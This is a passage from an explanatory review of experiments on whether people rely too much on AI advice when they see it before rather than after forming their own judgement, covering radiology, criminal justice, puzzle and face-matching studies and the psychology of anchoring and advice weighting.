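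Findings at Mars were either present or absent, so a radiologist who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. On the findings used for the tie calculation, AI-before raised agreement with correct advice from 94% to 96% and with wrong advice from 34% to 38%. If those small differences are real, showing the advice first made radiologists follow the AI more but did not make them better at choosing when to follow it.

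Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between AI-before and AI-after. In the reanalysis, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice relied on it at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to follow it. The AI-before participants had given no first answers, so their reliance is harder to measure. Still, two arrangements can produce similar accuracy for different reasons, which comparing accuracy alone would not show.

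### What distorts experiments

Researchers studying overreliance need the AI to make mistakes, so they often show participants more mistakes than users would normally see. The loan AI was 85% accurate in its general evaluation but only 67% accurate on the loans that participants judged. With the gaps from the Mars study, an experiment with a 67% accurate AI would find a tie, but AI-before would lead by 1.1 points in real use with an 85% accurate AI. Researchers can correct for this by reporting participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so others can put a realistic q into the formula. The correction is incomplete if the extra mistakes made participants more suspicious of the AI.

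Whether reliance counts as overreliance also depends on what researchers tell participants about the AI. If they say it is right 90% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time, participants who follow it are responding reasonably to false information. Calling them overreliant would mistake their trust in the researchers for trust in the AI. Seven of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI, which makes errors easy to control but may not reproduce those of a real system.

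Fogliato and colleagues favoured difficult cases to improve their chance of detecting anchoring, but such cases can exaggerate the effect of order. When the AI flagged a finding on which the researchers expected experts to disagree, radiologists marked it present 73% of the time with AI-before and 64% with AI-after. The rates were almost equal for the other flagged findings. Everyday work includes more easy cases, so the average effect there would probably be smaller. The correct answers for difficult images are also less certain, because they come from a panel whose members disagreed.

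Most participants also have little at stake. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used lay participants, and in about half of them, researchers acknowledged problems with this or with tasks that had little to do with participants' expertise. Jakubik's group paid participants $1.50, plus a bonus for good performance. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to overrely when a right answer matters much more to them, such as when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss. A doctor who could harm a patient may check the advice more carefully than someone earning a small bonus, though she may also have less time.

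In some tasks, participants lose nothing by following the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, and found that the AI alone did better than the people it was assisting. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding the participants' judgement to the AI's. Anyone who copied the AI would have saved time and improved their score. An arrangement that encourages copying will look good in such an experiment, even if it would work badly in a hospital where the AI has serious blind spots.

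### Do long experiments cause overreliance?

Participants often judge 20 to 50 cases in a row, which is tiring and may make them careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people, who each read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. The AI's prediction appeared above each biography, making this an AI-before design. The AI was wrong once in every block of five, and the order was random, so the researchers could track overreliance over time without worrying that the later cases were harder.

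Agreement with the AI rose by about 0.2 percentage points per biography, or roughly 11 points over the whole series. Participants also spent less time on each biography as they went on. Those who did all 50 in one session went from about 24 seconds to about 11, according to the fitted trend. Overreliance rose as well, except among people who worked in several short sessions and saw no explanations of the AI's predictions.

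This looks like growing carelessness, but participants may instead have come to trust an AI that was right four times out of five. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do only five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. If tiredness were the cause, this group should have overrelied less. The researchers found no clear benefit, and one of their analyses found more overreliance in this group. But participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. The experiment also had too few participants to settle the question.

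Long series of cases are realistic for some users. Radiologists who screen mammograms read many similar images in one sitting, most of them normal, so an experiment with 50 cases may be a better guide for them than one with five. The longer experiment may overstate the problem for a doctor who consults a tool twice a week.

### Is there a standard test?

Researchers have not agreed on a benchmark for appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies up to December 2025 and found that 13 of the 22 experiments they included reported a measure of overreliance, eight of underreliance and ten of relative AI reliance. If an experiment reports only overreliance, any design that makes people ignore the AI will look better, because the experiment doesn't count the good advice they reject.

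A single test might not be enough. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the effect of AI support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both whether people recover from errors and how confident they feel. For studies of advice order, a useful minimum would be to measure accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, report the AI's real error rate, and include a group that works without AI.

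Language models make measurement even harder. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies of AI-assisted decisions have typically used systems that predict a single label, such as "benign" or "malignant". A language model may instead give a doctor three possible diagnoses, a recommended test and a page of reasoning. If she keeps two of the diagnoses and orders a different test, she has accepted only part of the advice, and researchers must judge each part separately before they can say whether she relied on it too much.

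## How does seeing the advice first change a judgement?

In the Mars study, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it a little more often than those who answered first. Researchers have suggested that the advice may act as an anchor, shorten the search for other evidence, or make unclear evidence look like confirmation. They have also suggested that it may save people the work of thinking a case through, or that people may follow it because they have good reason to believe it. Answering first also distorts judgement in its own ways, so a difference between seeing the advice before and after answering doesn't show which order is responsible.

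### Anchoring on the advice

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, an uninformative number changed people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45% (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*).

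A common explanation is that people start from the number they are shown, the anchor, and adjust until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop early, at the end of the plausible range nearest the anchor. An AI's recommendation usually contains information, so it is a sensible place to start. The mistake would be to adjust too little when the evidence in the case supports a different answer.

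Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this as a formula for a yes-or-no question:

odds of "yes" = (evidence in the case)^α × (AI's advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

Each term in brackets is a ratio that measures how strongly that source favours "yes" over "no". If all three exponents are 1, the person weighs everything according to probability theory. Anchoring means β is above 1. Suppose the evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, the AI's advice favours "yes" by 2 to 1, and the person had no view beforehand. With β at 1, the odds of "yes" are 1/3 × 2, or 2 to 3, and she answers "no". With β at 2, the odds are 1/3 × 2², or 4 to 3, and she answers "yes".

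Rastogi and colleagues then tested whether extra time helps people move away from the anchor. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, each worker judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases. On the 36 test cases it was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, chosen so that workers would know enough to spot the error. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block of the test, and could not move on early.

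On the reversed predictions, workers disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases they disagreed only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. This fits the idea that adjustment takes time, but the evidence is weak. The fitted trend was an increase of about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. The study also had no group working without AI, so nobody knows how often workers would have made the same mistakes alone.

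In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues wanted to find out whether limited time does more good if people spend most of it on cases where the AI's confidence is low. The 479 workers did the same task, but the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so the workers had information that it lacked.

| Group | Time per case | Accuracy on all 40 cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
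|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so no arrangement clearly beat people working without it. Giving workers extra time on cases where the AI was unsure made almost no difference until the researchers also told them whether the AI's confidence was low or high. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label alone may have caused the whole difference.

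One result doesn't fit the simple account that less time means more anchoring. Workers who had only 10 seconds for the AI's confident predictions agreed with 84% of them, compared with 88% in the constant-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that workers came to distrust the AI because they got extra time only for its weak cases, without knowing why.

Wrong advice had the largest effect in the table. When the AI was wrong and unsure, accuracy was about 37% with its advice and about 62% without it, even when both groups had 25 seconds. People clearly gave up many correct answers they would have reached alone, though it is less clear that they were wrong to do so.

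### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

Collins objects to calling this behaviour anchoring bias. The workers had been told that the AI was 85% accurate and had seen this confirmed in the practice cases. Someone who believes that should follow the AI often, and will be wrong on the cases where it is wrong. To avoid any loss of accuracy on those cases, they would have to ignore the advice completely.

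The objection is strong because the false claim about the AI's accuracy is enough to make deferring to it sensible. Suppose a worker is right 62% of the time alone, believes that the AI is right 85% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when the AI is right and she is wrong (0.85 × 0.38 = 0.323) or the reverse (0.15 × 0.62 = 0.093). She should therefore expect the AI to be right in 0.323 / 0.416, or 78%, of their disagreements, and should usually give way. With the AI's real accuracy of 60%, the figure would be 48%, and giving way would gain her nothing.

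Collins also notes that the groups who followed wrong advice less often also followed right advice less often, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks people usually adjust too far from an AI's answer, and cites a 2024 review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human–AI combinations usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The review is weaker support for his view than it seems, because people can also do worse than the AI by misjudging when to follow it.

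The objection is a good reason not to call the result "bias" in these two experiments, but it can't explain an effect of order, which Rastogi and colleagues did not test. Someone who weighs the case and the advice correctly should reach the same answer whichever they see first. If two groups have the same cases, the same AI and the same information about its accuracy, but the order changes their answers, at least one group is weighing something badly.

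One result from Fogliato and colleagues' study of the Mars radiologists is hard to explain as reasonable updating. The red triangle added no information to the percentage already on the screen, yet it had more effect on radiologists who saw it from the start. Sensible trust may still explain most of their agreement with the AI, and anchoring the small part that depends on order.

### Do people search less?

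Early advice may also lead to automation bias: a doctor who sees "pneumonia" beside an X-ray finds something that fits and stops looking.

The clearest evidence on how seeing advice first affects searching for more information comes from studies of advice between people. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who saw advice first with people who formed their own opinion first. In one study, the advice-first group was more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for additional cues. Across all five, fewer of the advice-first group's estimates were close to the advice. The researchers call this a push-away effect.

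In some of these studies, participants guessed people's ages from photographs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*. In an online survey of 605 people, half received a suggested age before they saw the photo, and the others guessed first. The researchers presented the advice as one other person's answer, although it was the median of many guesses. People who guessed first and found the advice close to their own number took this as a good sign and settled near it. People who saw the advice first used it as a starting point and moved a little up or down.

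A further experiment, with 1,232 people, included bad advice, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. The advice-first group stayed too close to bad advice and moved away from good advice. Always shifting a few years from the advice would produce both errors, because it makes a good estimate worse and barely improves a very bad one. People who guessed first were more accurate than the advice-first group, though both groups did better than people with no advice.

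People may respond differently to advice from an AI system with a reputation for accuracy than to advice from an anonymous survey-taker. The Mars radiologists agreed with the AI more when they saw its output first, and some of them complained of spending time looking for things that were not there. In those cases the advice lengthened the search, at least in the places the AI had flagged. The researchers timed each image as a whole, so they could not tell whether the radiologists looked less carefully at the rest of it.

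### Finding what the advice suggests

Advice can also change how a person interprets the evidence she does examine. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. For example, a faint shadow on a lung could be a small growth or an overlapping blood vessel. If the AI has just suggested a growth, she may see one, and then count the shadow as independent support for the AI's suggestion. In the formula above, she would be counting the advice twice, once directly and once through her reading of the image.

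In three experiments reported in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) had some people see an adviser's estimate before making their own, while others made their own first. The order matters because two people who reach the same number separately both have some reason to be more confident, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if one has already seen the other's number.

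There are hints of this at Mars. One radiologist described wondering whether they "could 'see' why it [the AI] may have read it that way". When a radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the AI-before group wanted a colleague's opinion in 1% of cases and the AI-after group in 3%. When the radiologist reported something that the AI had not flagged, the figures were 11% and 6%. So the AI-before group seems to have found agreement more reassuring and disagreement more worrying. The differences are small compared with their standard errors, and they show a change in confidence but not that anyone saw the image differently.

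A person's own answer can have the same effect. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with what they already believed. Similarly, a radiologist who has written "no growth" may be more inclined to explain the shadow away when the AI disagrees. Showing the AI's advice after the person answers therefore changes which hypothesis they favour when interpreting the evidence, but does not guarantee that they interpret it neutrally.

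### Saving effort

The simplest explanation is that people copy the AI's answer because working it out themselves is tiring. They can do this without anchoring on the advice or misreading the evidence. Someone may believe that her own analysis would improve the decision slightly but not enough to justify the effort, especially if the AI is usually right and a mistake would hurt nobody.

Extra time would also reduce this kind of copying, since it makes checking easier, so the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues can't separate copying from anchoring. Collins similarly argues that the researchers could observe only disagreement, and a person may disagree because she has adjusted away from the AI's answer or because she defers to it by default but noticed a clear reason not to.

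If people are saving effort, order should matter less when mistakes are serious. The Mars results fit this. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need immediate care, radiologists marked it present 76% of the time with AI-before and 65% with AI-after. For findings that did need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. But they chose this analysis after seeing their results, and the standard errors were 3 or 4 percentage points, so the pattern needs testing in another study.

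### What goes wrong when people answer first

Psychologists were studying the order of advice between people well before AI tools were common. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, examined the difference between seeing advice before making a choice and seeing it afterwards. The title suggests a problem with each order, since early advice may cue the choice and late advice may conflict with one already made. In the set-up that later became standard, people see another person's advice after making their own judgement, as in AI-after, so researchers can calculate the weight of advice.

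People usually give their own opinion too much weight when they receive advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) summarise the research this way in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* and add that people's estimates would be more accurate if they moved further towards the advice.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested what happens when people can't form their own opinion. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group was told what each food was, gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other group saw only a letter, such as "D", in place of the food's name, along with six people's estimates.

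The students who didn't know the food were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories, against 76 for the students who knew it. The advice had helped the informed students, who started with an average error of 91, but they kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases. They ended up about as accurate as the average of two randomly chosen opinions, although they had six, including their own. A plain average of all six would have been off by 55.

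People can discount advice even when they have no recorded answer to defend, so this finding doesn't favour AI-before. In the second study, none of the 89 participants gave a first estimate. The informed group saw the food's name together with six estimates and answered once, the same order as AI-before but with human advice. Their average error was 76, the same as in the informed group that had answered first, while the uninformed group's was 66. Knowing the food was enough to make people favour some opinions over others. A radiologist who sees the AI's output beside an X-ray can still form her own view and discount the AI, as these students did with the estimates.

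In the third study, people who did not know the food combined five estimates, then learned its name and could revise their answers. They changed about 80% of their answers and became more confident but no more accurate, with an average error of 64 before they learned the name and 66 afterwards. People who had known the name from the start had an average error of 78.

So it can help people to delay their own judgement until they have used the advice properly. Delaying has little use with a single AI system, though, because someone who sees the AI's estimate and not the case can only copy it, whereas the students gained by combining several people's estimates more evenly. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel add that people are justified in giving their own opinion extra weight when they know more than their advisers.

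They attribute the discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own estimates but not seeing those behind anyone else's, which makes their own seem better supported. They think commitment to a first answer mattered less in their studies because the questions were neutral and participants worked alone. It may matter more for a doctor who has entered a diagnosis in a patient's record.

The Mars radiologists who answered first behaved as if they had already decided, and often spent little time on the AI's output once they could see it. Of the 70 answers they changed, 47 were findings that the AI had flagged and they had not marked. They seem to have used the AI mostly to check for omissions, which is useful, but most of their disagreements with the AI remained. Making people answer first reduces their reliance on wrong advice in some experiments, as Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported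 in 2021, but it may also lead them to ignore correct advice.

### How much weight should the advice get?

A numerical example shows how AI-before can help by weakening one of these problems and hurt by creating another. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a quantity. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The person's errors have a standard deviation of 20, which is roughly their typical size, and the AI's have a standard deviation of 10. If the final estimate gives weight w to the AI and the rest to the person, then:

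standard deviation of the final error = √[(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²]

| Weight on the AI | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring the AI) | 20 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 (copying the AI) | 10 |

The best weight for the AI's advice depends on how precise each source is, as *Context of advice* explains. Here it is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8. The person's estimate is much less accurate than the AI's, but it should still get a weight of 0.2 because her errors sometimes cancel the AI's.

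Now suppose that people who answer first give the AI a weight of 0.3. If showing the advice first raises the weight to 0.7, the error falls from 14.3 to 9.2. This is the best case for AI-before. If people instead stop forming an estimate and copy the AI, they lose the benefit of a second opinion, but their error is 10, still well below the 14.3 of people who answered first. With these numbers, any weight between 0.6 and 1 is better than copying, and any lower weight is worse.

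The ranking changes if the AI is less accurate. If its errors also have a standard deviation of 20, copying its advice leaves the standard deviation at 20, whereas giving the advice a weight of 0.3 lowers it to 15.2. With the person's accuracy unchanged, copying beats a weight of 0.3 only while the AI's standard deviation is below about 14.7. A hospital that doesn't know how well its AI performs on its own patients can't tell which of the two is more accurate.

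Average error also doesn't show how large the error can be in rare bad cases. If the AI is 50 points too high and the person alone would have been exactly right, copying the AI produces an error of 50 points, the "best" weight of 0.8 an error of 40, and a weight of 0.3 an error of 15. Giving the AI too little weight increases error on most days but reduces it when the AI fails badly. Ideally the weight would vary from case to case, but people would need some sign of which cases are the bad ones.

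The assumption of independent errors matters just as much. If the person and the AI tend to be misled by the same cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's advice in this example rises to exactly 1 and her opinion adds nothing. Seeing the advice first can create such a correlation, because her own estimate then includes some of the AI's error. Her estimate can also influence the advice. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who tell an adviser their own number gain less from averaging the two opinions, because the opinions then share errors. The same researchers propose in *What’s Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) that thinking a question through first makes people more likely to share their answer when they ask for advice. Someone who works out an answer and then includes it in her question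 to a chatbot may lose much of the benefit of answering first.

### Telling the explanations apart

Final answers alone rarely show why someone followed the advice. Each explanation does predict something that researchers could look for.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Reasonable updating | People follow the AI less when they learn its true accuracy, and order makes no difference |
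| Anchoring | Advice still pulls estimates towards it when people know that it is worthless |
| Shorter search | Eye-tracking or click records show that people examine less of the case before answering |
| Reading evidence as confirmation | People examine the same evidence but describe its unclear parts differently |
| Saving effort | Copying falls when mistakes cost more or checking becomes easier |
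| Discounting after answering first | People move too little towards advice that they know to be better than their own |

Several of these can happen together. A tired radiologist may search less to save effort, then interpret the little she has seen in the AI's favour. Some test results also fit more than one explanation. Higher pay for right answers, for instance, should reduce copying, but it may also make people adjust further from an anchor. A stronger experiment would vary when participants see the advice and what they know about the AI's accuracy, include some advice they know to be random, and record what they look at.

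The right design depends on why people follow the AI. If they believe an inflated claim about its accuracy, the remedy is to correct the claim, and making them answer first would add work without addressing the cause. If they have stopped examining the rest of the image, an accurate figure for the AI's performance may not make them look again, so the tool has to give them a reason to.

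## What do experiments with lay participants show?

In direct comparisons, lay participants were usually about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own first answer. Those who answered first often followed wrong advice less, but the difference was smaller than some of the best-known figures suggest. The largest gain from showing the advice first comes from an experiment in which the advice was always right.

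Researchers recruited most of these participants online, and most of the AI systems were simulated or gave one fixed answer per case, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

### Predicting re-arrest

Two criminal justice experiments had different results on whether accuracy depends on seeing the algorithm's estimate before or after making one's own. In Green and Chen (2019), participants estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants who gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found no clear difference in accuracy between the orders in their original analysis.

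Part of the disagreement may come from how the scores were compared. Fogliato's group studied both yes-or-no predictions and probabilities. For each, Guo and colleagues calculated the best score an ideal decision-maker could have achieved, and found that it differed between the AI-before and AI-after groups. Because the two groups didn't have quite the same opportunity to do well, comparing their raw scores could hide a small effect of order or create a false one.

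Agudo and colleagues put the accuracy of real algorithms for this kind of task at around two-thirds. At that level, showing the advice first improves decisions overall only if it helps more than half as much when the advice is right as it hurts when the advice is wrong. Two experiments with slightly different defendants or instructions could easily fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

People can also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate, and could answer again. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. Since all participants answered before seeing the advice, it is unclear whether the order or the program's modest accuracy made them reluctant.

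### Judging guilt after wrong advice

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see AI advice before or after making their own judgment. They used a fictitious AI system modelled on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion, though two were less clear than the others. The AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

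Both groups completed the same two steps, in opposite orders. In one step, participants saw the AI's rating and either confirmed it or changed it to high, medium or low. In the other, they gave their own rating on the same three-point scale, with no AI on the screen. In the case where the AI was wrong, these shares of participants gave the right rating:

| Group | Own rating, no AI on the screen | Confirming or modifying the AI's rating |
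|---|---|---|
| AI-before (76 people) | 36.8% (after seeing the advice) | 34.2% |
| AI-after (74 people) | 66.2% (before seeing the advice) | 43.2% |

The 29-point gap between 66.2% and 36.8% is good evidence that wrong advice harms people's judgement, and that the harm persists after the advice is no longer on screen. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, and the AI-after group had not yet seen the AI when they gave those ratings, so they were in effect a control group.

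After seeing the AI's advice, the AI-after group's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and at least 17 of the 49 people who had first answered correctly no longer did. The group's final accuracy was 9 points higher than the AI-before group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a real AI-after tool, the decision that counts is the one made after the advice, so these results don't show that answering first protects it.

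The 95% confidence interval for the lead, calculated from the counts, runs from about 7 percentage points worse to 25 points better, so answering first may have given substantial protection or none. Agudo and colleagues conclude that an AI's mistakes are likely to damage the final decision even when the person has first made an accurate judgement.

Only 15 people in the AI-before group and 10 in the AI-after group accepted the wrong rating. By subtraction, 35 and 32 people, respectively, chose "medium", which also counted as wrong. The advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. A "medium" rating would still be worse for an innocent defendant than the witness statements justified.

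The wording of the last step may also have weakened any protection that answering first provided. Participants in the AI-after group had just given their own rating, but the researchers then asked them to confirm or modify the AI's rating. An ordinary AI-after tool would return to the person's own answer and let them keep it. The experiment therefore tested adding an extra question to a system like RisCanvi, and another version of AI-after might have done better.

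Correct AI advice helped about as much as wrong advice had hurt. After seeing the advice, 63.2% of the AI-before group accurately rated both of the cases the AI got right, compared with 35.1% of the AI-after group, who had not yet seen it. The second figure is low partly because it requires two right answers. Someone with a 60% chance on each case would get both right only 36% of the time. This again compares people with and without advice. The paper gives no figure for the AI-after group once they had seen the correct rating, so it can't show whether people use good advice better when they see it before or after making their own judgment.

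The second experiment was larger and more sensitive. It had 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico, Spain and Chile, and nine cases, and the AI got three of them wrong. The researchers removed the ambiguous witness statements and asked participants for their own ratings from 0 to 100.

Wrong advice again shifted people's ratings of the probability of guilt in the wrong direction. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average rating was 28.2 among people who had seen the wrong advice and 18.1 among those who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 with the wrong advice and 79.8 without it. Correct advice moved the ratings by only 2.0 and 3.5 points in the right direction, and neither difference was significant on its own.

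Agudo and colleagues infer that correct advice is less useful than it may seem. But they deliberately made the cases easy, so people were already close to the right answer and correct advice could improve their answers only a little. It could help much more in cases that people find hard.

The two groups' final decisions were almost equally accurate. At the confirm-or-modify step, 31.3% of the AI-after group were right about all three cases in which the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the AI-before group. In the AI-after group, 21.1% accepted wrong advice at least once, compared with 24.2% in the AI-before group. The confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 13 points better with AI-after. Showing the advice afterwards is therefore unlikely to protect people much from wrong advice in this set-up, though a small benefit is still possible.

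### Choosing healthier ingredients

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known experimental evidence for making people think before they see advice. Participants looked at a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar taste. The experiment tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to interrupt quick agreement with the AI. Depending on the version, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it.

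Together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simpler designs that showed the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Agudo and colleagues report that participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less than those who saw it first, and did better when the AI was wrong. Neither group avoided the AI's mistakes completely.

It is harder to tell how much each design contributed. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that the 2021 paper combines the results for advice on request with those for the other designs. This matters because someone who waits for the advice spends time with the case without committing to an answer. If waiting works as well as answering first, a designer could leave out the form for the first answer and avoid the risk that people defend that answer.

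Participants tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they performed worse. A company that tests a tool by asking users which version they like could therefore choose the one that leads to more mistakes. The designs that improved performance helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy mental effort.

### Solving puzzles against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues studied the effects of showing AI advice before or after people made their own decision when they were under time pressure. American participants, working online, prescribed medicine to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For example, certain symptoms might cause low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with thirst and other symptoms might be treated with tranquillisers. The screen showed all the information needed to choose the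 right medicine.

Choosing the best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It gave an intermediate symptom as the reason for each recommendation. Overreliance meant choosing the medicine the AI recommended when it was wrong or inferior.

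In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, some with timers and some without. The timers showed a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds for revising an answer under AI-after. Participants could exceed these limits, but the timer's numbers turned orange and then red.

Without timers, the two orders gave similar results. Participants with AI-before scored 0.77 and took 76 seconds per alien, while those with AI-after scored 0.79 and took 79 seconds. They followed 41% and 36% of the AI's poor recommendations, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

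With timers, the AI-before group took 41 seconds per alien and the AI-after group took 55. Overreliance rose to 59% with AI-before and 44% with AI-after, a significant difference, but the scores were still close, at 0.74 and 0.76. The timers lowered scores most for people working without AI, from 0.66 to 0.51.

The gap of 15 percentage points in overreliance had little effect on accuracy, partly because poor recommendations made up only 40% of the total, so the extra overreliance affected about 6% of all puzzles. If half of those recommendations were only inferior, which lost participants half a point, following them would have lowered the average score by at most 0.045. Some of those participants would have chosen badly anyway, and others probably gained from following good recommendations more often.

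The time saving was much larger. At these average speeds, someone with AI-before would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn roughly 22 points, compared with 22 aliens and about 17 points for someone with AI-after. That speed matters most if untreated patients are waiting, as in a hospital backlog.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks with the timers alternately on and off. Here AI-before was faster than AI-after even without timers (48 seconds against 65). Overreliance was also higher with AI-before (51% against 37%), but the researchers found a significant difference in overreliance only between AI-after and a group that received a random mixture of arrangements.

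In the alternating blocks, people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. The researchers therefore gave each person only one condition in the main experiment. The timer's lasting effect also suggests that one rushed shift could change how people use a tool when they later have more time.

The mixed group received no advice for some aliens, AI-before for others and AI-after for the rest. Without timers, this group followed poor AI-before recommendations more often than people who always had AI-before. Noti and Chen had found a similar "scarcity effect", in which people rely more on advice they see less often. With timers, Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because time pressure had already raised overreliance.

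People who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group with timers, the more reliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. The less reliant half were about equally accurate with either and were faster on hard puzzles with AI-before. Personality questions asked at the start were poor predictors, so a designer would probably have to detect overreliance from people's behaviour.

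In AI-after designs, where people answer before seeing the AI's advice, time pressure can affect the first answer or the revision, and the effects may differ. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, while giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on it less. People with only a few seconds to revise may find it easiest to keep their first answer.

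The effect of order may be larger in other tasks than in these puzzles. The puzzles were new to everyone and hard to solve by intuition, so even the AI-before group had to think. The AI's explanation was also easy to check. People who judge familiar cases quickly may benefit more from a step that slows them down.

### Matching faces

The most recent of these comparisons used a much more accurate AI. Kokje and colleagues asked people living in Germany to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The advice came from FaceNet, a real face-recognition program from 2015, which judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often.

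#### Advice on request

In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. The AI's answer was on the screen for half of the pairs. For the other half, it stayed hidden unless the participant pressed a key, and participants pressed it for only 26.5% of those pairs.

Overall accuracy didn't differ clearly between participants who always saw the AI's answer and those who had to ask for it. Participants who always saw it did slightly better when the AI was right, while those who had to ask did somewhat better when it was wrong, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Much of this is because advice can't help or mislead people who never look at it.

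When participants pressed a key to ask for the AI's answer, they agreed with it more than when it was always on the screen. They chose when to ask, so this doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting. Kokje and colleagues suggest that participants asked when they were unsure, which is also when people have most reason to accept help. The comparison between having to ask and always seeing the advice is more reliable, because the researchers decided which pairs appeared under each arrangement.

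A second experiment, with 77 people, always showed the AI's answer but varied access to a score for how similar the faces were. When the score was available on request, participants asked for it on 12% of the pairs the AI got right and 20% of those it got wrong. They also followed the AI less after asking. People therefore seem to have asked for advice when they doubted their own judgment and for the score when they doubted the AI's. Their doubts about the AI were somewhat justified, but the score did not make them more accurate overall.

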